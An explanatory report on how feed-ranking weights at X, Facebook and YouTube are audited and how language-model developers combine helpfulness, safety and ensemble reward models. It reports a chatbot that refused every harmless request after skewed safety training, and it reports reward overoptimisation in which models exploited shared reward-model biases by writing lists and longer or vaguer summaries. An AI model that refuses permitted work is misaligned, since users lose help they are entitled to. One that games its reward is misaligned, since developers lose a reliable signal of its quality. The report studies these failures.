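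Two experiments support this. Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month those users were more active by most measures, with impressions up about 0.4%, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group.

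Early results would have led to the wrong decision in both cases. According to Cunningham and colleagues, teams typically run experiments for one or two weeks to decide whether to launch a change, and measure their progress against holdouts over six to twelve months. Facebook's result came after two years, which is longer than either period. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince colleagues that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

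The evidence is much weaker than the participants' agreement suggests. The two-year Facebook result and the YouTube result both come from books, and the paper doesn't give the size of either long-term effect. Facebook removed several quality terms at once, and the terms for clickbait and for sites crowded with advertisements had the biggest impact, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rewarding informative posts. Platforms also have other reasons to give quality some weight, including pressure from advertisers and regulators, so the weights they use are weak evidence that quality improves retention. People who attend a workshop on alternatives to engagement may also favour those alternatives more than their colleagues do.

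Participants had no agreed method for finding the weights that maximise retention, because large, long experiments can test only a few combinations and observational data is biased. They did agree that actions that take more time, effort or intent tend to predict retention better, so a long comment is worth more than a short one, and a repost with text more than one without. Facebook's 2018 points followed the same order, and their history suggests that an action can help bring people back without showing that they liked what they saw.

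The group reported that engagement and quality often conflict, especially on politics and health. Two other platforms told the workshop that they, like Facebook, used modified ranking for civic and health content. Negative feedback can help identify poor posts. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on actions such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in ranking. The share of posts that users called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

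Cunningham and colleagues consider better quality signals and surveys about individual posts the most promising near-term options. Five of the seven platforms already used such surveys. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But one platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. By Milli and colleagues' rule, a signal this noisy should get less weight than its value-faithfulness alone would suggest. Several platforms said at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

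## How outside researchers test what feed weights do, 2023 to 2026

Companies can compare their signals with their own retention data, but outside researchers usually see only the posts that reach someone's screen, and many formulas can produce the same screen. In the invented feed with the holiday photograph and the parking quarrel, raising the reply weight from 5 to 10 put the quarrel first. Keeping the weight at 5 and doubling the predicted replies to both posts would give the same scores. The quarrel would also come first if a filter removed the photograph before scoring.

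An outside audit can show what the whole system promotes, but seldom which weight causes it. Researchers have done much of this work on Twitter, now X, partly because its users can switch between a ranked feed and a chronological one.

### Comparing the ranked feed with a chronological one

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited the feeds of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter published its table of weights. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, and covered the page so that nobody read them early. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said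 whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the other side.

The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings of chronological tweets typically vary.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
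| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards readers' political opponents (+0.24), and its tweets made readers feel worse about those opponents (−0.17). GPT-4, a language model, labelled the same tweets and its labels showed a similar pattern, so the result doesn't depend only on readers' interpretations.

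Readers liked the ranked feed slightly more overall, but they did not prefer its political tweets, which fits the decision by Facebook and other platforms to rank civic posts differently. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the site. The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit captured each feed at only one moment.

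Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one also changes more than the order of posts, since the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports that X's ranked feed contained 80% more toxic content than the chronological feed for left-leaning users, with no significant difference for right-leaning users. It also contained over 22% more right-leaning content for left-leaning users, and 17% less left-leaning content for right-leaning users. Left-leaning users probably follow mostly people who agree with them, so adding posts from other accounts would show them more right-leaning content under almost any weights. If the popular posts on X lean right, the choice of which posts to rank, rather than the weights, could account for much of both political results.

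### Comparing feeds with users' values

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts and measuring which of them the algorithm favoured. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American users of X about the 19 basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz’s theory, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A language model then scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

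The researchers compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with the ranking in their feed. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means they are reversed. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The correlation with the values the algorithm favoured was −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A replication found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans, so the mismatch is well supported for Democrats, but the correlation for Republicans is close to zero. On average, both groups thought the algorithm slightly favoured their own values.

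To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did during the next 24 hours. The table shows how well the values in the posts participants acted on matched their own values.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Their explanation is a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the model learns to predict more such replies, and the large weight on replies moves similar posts up the feed. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the study found people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That overstates the result, because people's likes and reposts clearly matched their values, and the only negative correlation, for Democrats' replies, was small.

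The evidence for the loop is thin. Only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people, had value labels. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, so if that share applies to the labelled actions, the finding about replies depends on about 65 of them. Epstein and colleagues say X weighted predicted replies up to 27 times as heavily as likes, but that ratio comes from the table of spring 2023, about 18 months before they collected the feeds. Since replies are rare, a weight of 27 might do little more than give them the same total influence as likes. The researchers call for a causal test of the loop, which their study was not designed to provide.

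### Changing the order with a browser extension

Researchers can test a ranking's effect without the company's help by changing the ranking on the user's computer. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,256 American users of X in the summer of 2024, in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published the study in 2025. When a participant opened the feed, a browser extension sent the posts to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed.

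Participants saw their normal feed for three days, then the extension changed it for seven. One experiment moved every hostile post far down the feed. A separate experiment inserted extra hostile posts that matched the reader's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group with an unchanged feed. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment, and they answered short in-feed surveys about their emotions.

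| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Anger while reading, out of 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that two points equal about three years of growing hostility between American parties. But the 95% interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the real effect could be close to zero. Oddly, a 91% cut and a 23% increase had effects of similar size. The true effects may differ, since the intervals are wide, or unfamiliar posts from other people's feeds may have had a stronger effect than the usual ones. The changes in emotion had disappeared by the time of the survey taken after the experiment.

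This is much better evidence of cause than a comparison of two feeds, because the experiment randomly assigned people to a feed order. But it tests a weight that X did not have. Moving every hostile post down is like adding a hostility signal to the formula with a weight so negative that no number of predicted likes can offset it. The experiment shows what such a term might do, but not whether the existing weights on likes and replies had put the hostile posts in their original positions. The extension deleted no posts. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that this was a precaution because of concerns about censorship.

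The study found no significant effect on engagement, but it was too small to show that X could adopt the change without losing engagement. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These drops of 16% and 38% may be due to chance. LinkedIn's automated tuning treated a 1% fall in a secondary metric as the limit, so a test that can't distinguish a 16% loss from no loss would not reassure people deciding whether to launch the change.

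A larger experiment gave mixed results. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or one of five alternative rankings. The experiment covered three platforms at once and ran for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers conclude that promoting posts that bridge political divides can improve some social outcomes without necessarily reducing engagement. However, participants reported more negative experiences on social media, and the rankings had no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. The extension that changed the rankings worked only on desktop computers, so anyone who also used a phone still saw the companies' own rankings there, which would weaken any effect.

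### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used X's own settings. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to either the ranked feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

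People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more, and their opinions became more conservative, than people who stayed on the chronological feed. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president positively. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other party did not change measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions.

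The accounts people followed may explain the difference. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. At the end of the study, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from turning the algorithms off. Audits that use a chronological feed as a neutral baseline may understate the algorithm's total effect, because it has already influenced whom people follow.

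The researchers can't rule out the alternative explanation that people who had chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways the survey missed. Only about 85% of participants said they mostly or always used the assigned feed. The effects came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

Gauthier and colleagues also found that conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The difference was smaller for liberal posts, which made up 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts by news organisations were 58% less common in the ranked feed.

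A feed can show less news and tilt conservative without a political weight, or even a badly chosen engagement weight. A news organisation that posts all day fills a chronological feed, but Twitter's published code reduced the score of an author's second and third posts. That rule was meant to add variety, but it could have removed much of the news. The code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by 2 or 4. If conservative activists subscribed more often than other people, that multiplier could have produced a conservative tilt by itself.

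### Letting users set the weights

If a company's weights don't reflect what users value, one remedy is to let users choose their own. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a version of X's feed with a slider for each of Schwartz's 19 values. Users could set each slider anywhere from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the program ranked posts by the sum of these scores, weighted by the slider settings. The formula left out predicted likes and replies, but X's algorithm had already used such predictions to choose the roughly 200 posts to be ranked.

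To test whether people could recognise the result, the researchers showed participants two unlabelled feeds, one ranked by values and one by X, and asked which was which. In the first study, 141 people compared feeds ranked by a single value they held strongly, and were right 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They were right 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and 62% if they had moved more than one. Some of those who could move all 19 sliders complained that there were too many choices.

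Recognising a feed is a low standard. Participants used the system for one session, and the test didn't measure whether they preferred their own feed or would come back to it. The order of posts was almost unrelated to X's, with the two rankings agreeing on about 53% of random pairs. The researchers take this as a sign that X's ranking does not reflect the values users want to see. But an alphabetical ranking would also agree with X's about half the time, so low agreement shows only that the two rankings measure different things.

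Users who set weights face the same problems as engineers. Equal settings for pleasure and humility don't give the two values equal effective weights if few posts express humility. Pleasure was the strongest value in participants' original feeds.

The sum also favours posts that express many values at once. Suppose a user sets the slider for caring to 1 and six others to 0.5. A post that scores 3 on each of those six values gets 9 points, while a post that expresses only caring, as strongly as possible, gets 6. The researchers found that all 19 values became stronger on average in the re-ranked feeds, including ones users had not asked for.

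Users who replace the company's weights therefore control only part of the system, because somebody else still chooses the list of values, the model that scores the posts and the posts available for ranking. The other worry is that people will filter out everything they disagree with. Ziv Epstein, who worked on both value studies, told 404 Media that feeds in which people see only their own values would be "a very scary and dark reality". Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far one person can move a value away from what the rest of the population sees. A company or regulator would have to choose that limit.

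### From hostile posts to faulty weights

To conclude from these audits that X's feed promotes hostile posts because its weights are wrong, researchers need evidence that the ranking caused the increase in hostile posts, that the weights were the part of the ranking responsible, and that different weights would serve people better.

The audits support the first step fairly well. Milli and colleagues compared the ranked feed with posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, and Epstein and colleagues held the set of available posts fixed. But such comparisons miss any effect ranking has on what people post. If years of ranking have led users to write angrier posts, the chronological feed also contains more anger.

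The second step is much harder. The model might overestimate replies to hostile posts, in which case the remedy is a better model. Multipliers outside the formula might also favour people who write hostile posts. Piccardi and colleagues also found that political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. If that is true across X, a lower weight on engagement would reduce political posts but do little about hostility. This fits poorly with Milli and colleagues' finding that the algorithm selected much angrier political tweets. The two studies measured different things a year and a half apart, and the finding about engagement was exploratory.

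The most direct evidence about a weight came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, in his response to the PNAS study by Epstein and colleagues. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as writing that the reply predictor had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to make people angry), and that X had known angry replies were bringing people more of it. The month before, the company had multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data, but his account supports the feedback loop that Epstein and colleagues proposed.

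Raising the score of friends' posts pushes strangers' posts down, much as Facebook's multipliers for close relationships did in 2018, so the remedy he describes did not require a lower weight on replies. An outsider who saw ragebait fall could easily have concluded that X had cut the reply weight. Identifying the cause requires changing one part of the system while holding the rest fixed. A company can do this in an A/B test, but outsiders generally can't. Legally required audits may give outsiders more access.

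These studies mostly judge whether different weights would be better by what people say they want, a standard with its own flaws. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed for each person using the ten tweets that person said they most wanted to see, out of the 20 or so they had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's feed. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. The pool was small, and a platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil opponents whom people would be glad to read.

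Survey answers about values are a less direct measure of what people want from a feed. In the slider experiment, the average correlation between people's values and the weights they chose was 0.39, so values explained only about 15% of the variation in the weights. Someone who cares about public safety may not want a feed full of crime reports. So the low correlation between people's values and their feeds in the PNAS study could partly reflect what they would have chosen anyway.

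Behaviour is not clearly a better standard. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually choose with recommendations based on what they would ideally choose. People were more likely to pick the recommendations based on their actual choices and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that judged its weights by clicks would prefer these recommendations, while one that measured how many users returned might prefer those based on ideal choices.

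## Combining reward models in language model training, 2022 to 2024

Companies that train language models also have to reconcile what people choose with what the company wants its system to do. When people compare clear instructions for making a bomb with a refusal, they may pick the instructions if asked which answer is more helpful, but they will pick the refusal if asked which is safer. A single reward model trained on both kinds of comparison implicitly weighs helpfulness against safety in its score, and the weighting depends partly on how many comparisons of each kind are in the training data. From 2022, developers split the score into parts and published several methods for combining them.

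### Sparrow's preferences and rules

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that could search the web for evidence. DeepMind trained one reward model on people's choices between answers and another to estimate the chance that Sparrow had broken a given rule. According to the survey *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024), there were 23 rules, including bans on threats and on claiming to have feelings or religious beliefs. When DeepMind trained a version with only the preference model, people liked its answers much more, but it broke the rules more often when people tried to provoke it.

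Sparrow's training reward added the two scores:

reward = normalised preference score + normalised average rule score

To normalise each score, DeepMind's training code subtracted the score's running average and divided by its running standard deviation. This gave both scores the same spread, and so roughly equal effective weights. DeepMind didn't have to pick a numerical weight, but it still chose to give the scores equal influence. Within the rule score, breaking the rule against threats counted as much as breaking the rule against claiming to have opinions. DeepMind also added rewards for valid and concise answers.

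Sparrow could also draft eight answers and show the user the best. DeepMind scored each answer by multiplying a preference term by the geometric mean of its rule scores. A single low rule score reduces the geometric mean more than the ordinary average. If an answer has a 99% chance of keeping each of 22 rules and a 5% chance of keeping the 23rd, the ordinary average is 0.95 and the geometric mean is 0.87.

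Training on both scores, with hostile questions mixed into the conversations, gave the lowest rate of violations. People still strongly preferred the resulting model to the untrained baseline. Developers still normalise rewards, though many now do so within a group of answers to the same prompt.

### Llama 2's switch between two scores

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for its Llama 2 chatbots. *Llama 2* (2023) argues that a single model would struggle because it would have to tell both good answers from bad ones and hostile prompts from innocent ones. The accuracy figures support this more strongly for helpfulness than for safety. On pairs where annotators found one answer significantly more helpful, the helpfulness model picked that answer 81% of the time and the safety model 65%. On the equivalent safety pairs, the safety model was right 94% of the time and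 the helpfulness model 90%.

Meta did not add the two scores. Its rule for each answer was:

- use the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky, or if the safety score is below 0.15
- otherwise use the helpfulness score

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. The training code then applied the logit function, log(p / (1 − p)), to put the scores back on an unlimited scale. It "whitened" the results by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and then subtracted the KL penalty.

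Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom, a prompt that Meta has not tagged. Answer A recommends a mixture of products that cleans well but gives off a poisonous gas, and answer B gives safe but duller advice. The scores below are invented, as are the average of 0.5 and standard deviation of 1.5 used for whitening.

| Step | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
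| Safety score | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Score the rule selects | 0.10 (safety) | 0.60 (helpfulness) |
| After the logit | −2.20 | 0.41 |
| After whitening | −1.80 | −0.06 |
| KL penalty, with λ at 0.01 and drift of 20 and 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Final reward | −2.00 | −0.16 |

The switch makes the reward change abruptly at the threshold. If answer A's safety score rose from 0.14 to 0.16, the rule would use its helpfulness score of 0.90 instead, and the reward would rise by about 2.7 standard deviations. Above the threshold, a higher safety score does not increase the reward on an untagged prompt.

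The rule also doesn't put safety strictly first. It compares scores from two different models as if they were on the same scale, so a harmless but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 would rank below the poisonous one, which has a safety score of 0.10.

Meta supports the threshold with two figures from its safety test set. Of the answers that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. Meta therefore accepted many misses in return for few false alarms, though the two figures do not establish that 0.15 was a better choice than 0.10 or 0.30.

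The test set also poorly represents the prompts on which the threshold matters. Meta asked its safety annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, but the threshold affects only untagged prompts, since tagged ones always use the safety score. About 44% of the answers in Meta's safety data were unsafe. If the test set had the same share, the published figures imply that the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of safe answers. If only 1% of answers to everyday prompts were unsafe, then at the same error rates roughly nine in ten flagged answers would be safe.

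Whitening keeps the reward on a constant scale, so a given KL weight always sets the same tradeoff between reward and drift from the original model. Meta set this weight, λ, to 0.01 for its two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, which let the larger models drift further for the same gain in reward.

The choice of training data also affected the weighting, though less visibly. Meta mixed 10% helpfulness data into the safety model's training because this improved the model's accuracy when both answers were safe, so the safety score also slightly reflects helpfulness. Meta also left out every comparison in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, so the safety model was trained on no examples in which helpfulness outweighed danger.

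Meta evaluated the training recipe only as a whole, so its results can't show whether the switch worked better than a weighted sum. More recent methods usually replace the switch with a limit and adjust the penalty for violating it during training.

### OpenAI's fitted weights

An OpenAI experiment showed the risk of letting training data set the trade-off between helpfulness and safety. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on helpfulness comparisons plus human safety comparisons, which made up only 1% of the total. The resulting chatbot got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test. Among the examples for harmless requests, refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. The researchers replaced one of the poorer answers to each harmless request with a stock refusal, and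 the next model no longer refused everything. They found the mistake only after a full training run. Such mistakes can also reach the public, as happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

Their alternative adds a score based on written rules to the helpfulness score:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A language model acting as a grader estimates each x, for example the probability that an answer apologises, refuses or criticises the user. There are 18 to 23 of these estimates, depending on whether the right response is a firm refusal, a sympathetic refusal or an answer.

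The researchers fitted the weights in four steps:

1. They took about 6,700 prompts and had a language model write four answers to each, for example an ideal refusal, two clumsy refusals and one answer with forbidden content.
2. They ranked the answers according to OpenAI's written policy.
3. For each pair, they calculated a loss of max(0, 1 + worse answer's total − better answer's total).
4. They adjusted the weights to make the average loss as small as possible.

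Suppose the helpfulness model scores an ideal refusal 1.0 and a harmful answer 2.5. The loss reaches zero only if the rules add at least 2.5 more to the refusal than to the harmful answer, for instance +1.0 for an ideal refusal and −1.5 for forbidden content. The weights are therefore in the same units as the helpfulness scores, which solves the problem of scale that DeepMind and Meta handled by normalising. The fit takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate.

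People labelled only 518 answers. The researchers used these to improve the grader's instructions and fitted the weights to the synthetic answers. The important human decision was the ranking, which came from policies that the paper treats as settled.

Human evaluators then judged three chatbots without knowing which was which.

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered |
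|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety comparisons | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, a kind of average that treats them equally, and the rule-based model scores higher. In a weighted average, the model trained on human comparisons would score higher if safety counted more than about 4.5 times as much as answering harmless requests. Some companies might weight safety that heavily. By OpenAI's own measure, 4.0% of the rule-based model's answers to 790 unsafe prompts from real users contained forbidden content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human comparisons.

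The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand on a smaller chatbot, in steps from 1 for an ideal answer to −1 for forbidden content. With these weights, 96.2% of answers were safe and the chatbot answered 90.3% of harmless requests, compared with 94.5% and 93.7% for the fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised the share of safe answers to 98.6% but lowered the share of harmless requests answered to 87.7%, because the weight on the helpfulness score stayed the same. (The paper's appendix swaps the labels of these two columns, as its text makes clear.) The fitted weights are thus one point on a trade-off between safety and helpfulness, and changing a single multiplier could have made the chatbot safer.

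Mu and colleagues expected written rules to be harder to use for subjective tasks such as essays, but developers extended the approach in 2025 and 2026 with rubric rewards.

### Nvidia's published weights

Nvidia published actual numbers. For the dataset *HelpSteer* (2023), people rated 37,000 answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected about 21,000 more carefully checked ratings from 0 to 4 and trained a reward model to predict all five. To train chatbots, they combined the predictions as

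score = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

One point of correctness is worth 1.23 points of helpfulness or 1.78 points of coherence. The effective weights of correctness and coherence differ more, because the human ratings had a standard deviation of 1.27 for correctness and only 0.65 for coherence, as most answers were already coherent. Correctness therefore had about 3.5 times the influence of coherence. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so shifting weight from one to the other would change few rankings.

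Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. This criterion is clear, but it makes the weights depend on the judgement of whoever labelled the answers. RewardBench was also the researchers' main test of their reward models, so it isn't an independent check on the weights.

The formula leaves out complexity and verbosity. A negative weight on verbosity could discourage padding, but a linear penalty like this always favours the shorter of two otherwise equal answers, even when the question needs detail. Nvidia treated length as a target when it trained chatbots with another technique, SteerLM. The model learned to write answers with requested ratings, and the researchers requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity.

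Leaving verbosity out of the three-part score did no obvious harm. The average answer had 1,497 characters after reinforcement learning, compared with 1,514 before. But the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.60 to 0.56, even though correctness had the largest weight. The researchers suspect that the training prompts included too few multiple-choice questions, in which case changing the weights would not have helped.

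Nvidia used the same kind of weighted sum in its 340-billion-parameter reward model. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), the company used that model to decide which of two answers its chatbot should learn to prefer. The model chose correctly on 87% of difficult pairs, compared with 54% for a language model acting as a judge. The weights affect the chatbot only through these choices, so someone inspecting the final training step would not see them.

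### Several reward models for one goal

Training can still exploit the errors in each of these separate models. An ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same goal, can help if its models make different errors.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores from a group of reward models: the mean, the worst case (the lowest score), and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, which is the variance of the scores multiplied by a weight. If one of five models badly overrates an answer, the mean rises. The worst case ignores the inflated score, and the third method subtracts a larger penalty because the scores vary more.

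| Method | Answer A: 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 7.0 | Answer B: 2.6, 2.5, 2.7, 2.6, 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.00 | 2.60 |
| Worst case | 1.90 | 2.50 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | 2.60 |

The mean puts answer A first, while the two cautious methods put B first.

In the experiments, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. A language model wrote two answers to each instruction from the AlpacaFarm dataset, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained groups of five much smaller reward models on these labels, using different random seeds. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They then optimised a language model against the small models and checked whether the gold score began to fall.

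When the system picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% with noisy labels. The two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues found little benefit from using more than four or five models, and little effect from changing the disagreement penalty within a reasonable range.

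In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion. Using human preference data, they trained 25 reward models for each task and model size by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared the same pretraining, as Coste's did.

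On a task of summarising Reddit posts, reward models picked the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model compared the chosen ones with the original model's output. Summaries picked by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining. Separate pretraining makes the errors more varied, but it takes a lot of compute.

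Even the best ensembles failed when every member had the same bias:

- A chatbot trained for helpfulness wrote about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data were lists.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

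None of the three methods of combining scores can correct such a bias. If all five models add one point for a list, the mean and the lowest score both rise by one point, and the variance stays the same. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that training can push a language model towards answers unlike any in the human data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

The two sets of results are compatible. The errors Coste and colleagues added to their labels were random, so they contained no pattern for every model to learn. Human preferences do contain patterns, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, and training exaggerates them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has since proved that an ensemble converges on the true reward if its members share no bias, and on the biased reward if they do, however many members it has.

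Ensembles also need less computing power than they once did. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three scoring layers on top of one model and found that they performed about as well as three full models. That test also used a gold reward model in place of people. Because the three layers share one underlying model, they probably share more errors than three full models would, so a company that wants protection from shared bias would do better to add a different kind of check, such as a direct measure of length.

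### Penalties that adjust during training

Instead of choosing a weight for harm, a developer can choose how much harm to allow and let training find the weight. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does this with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model learns which of two answers is more harmful, and also whether each is safe or unsafe. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the second lesson pushes unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so the scale has a meaningful zero point. The aim is the highest average reward for which average cost stays within a limit. At any moment, training maximises

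reward − μ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier μ is a weight that changes as training goes on. The software keeps a moving average of the cost, raises μ when that average exceeds the limit and lowers μ when it falls below. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, gives the update as

ln(new μ) = ln(old μ) + α × old μ × excess cost

where α controls the speed. Suppose α is 0.1 and μ starts at 1. If average cost exceeds the limit by 2, μ rises to 1.22. If it then exceeds the limit by 1, μ rises to 1.38, and if it next falls 1 below the limit, μ drops to 1.20. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the whole objective by 1 + μ, so at 1.38 reward has 42% of the total weight and cost 58%.

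The final μ is an exchange rate between reward and cost, so a developer who records it can apply the indifference check to it, as with any other weight. People still choose the cost limit, which is easier to discuss than a weight if they understand the cost scale.

*BeaverTails* (2023) reports that after this training, Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, received lower cost scores for its answers to prompts meant to provoke harm. Those scores also came from a cost model, so the test can't detect harms that the model fails to recognise, much as Facebook's interaction points could not be used to find faults in the points themselves.

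A limit on the average cost also allows a few very harmful answers if the rest are safe enough. For example, nine answers with a cost of −2 and one with a cost of 10 average −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several successors, including one that requires high statistical confidence that the limit is met and one, called RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Only a constraint like RAD's addresses rare, very harmful answers.

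The developer must also decide which goal to maximise and which to constrain. In an experiment on about 74,000 pairs of answers, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reversed the roles, maximising safety while requiring a minimum level of helpfulness. The average safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60, while helpfulness rose from −0.89 to the required −0.65. The task was much easier than training a chatbot because the system only had to choose between two existing answers each time.

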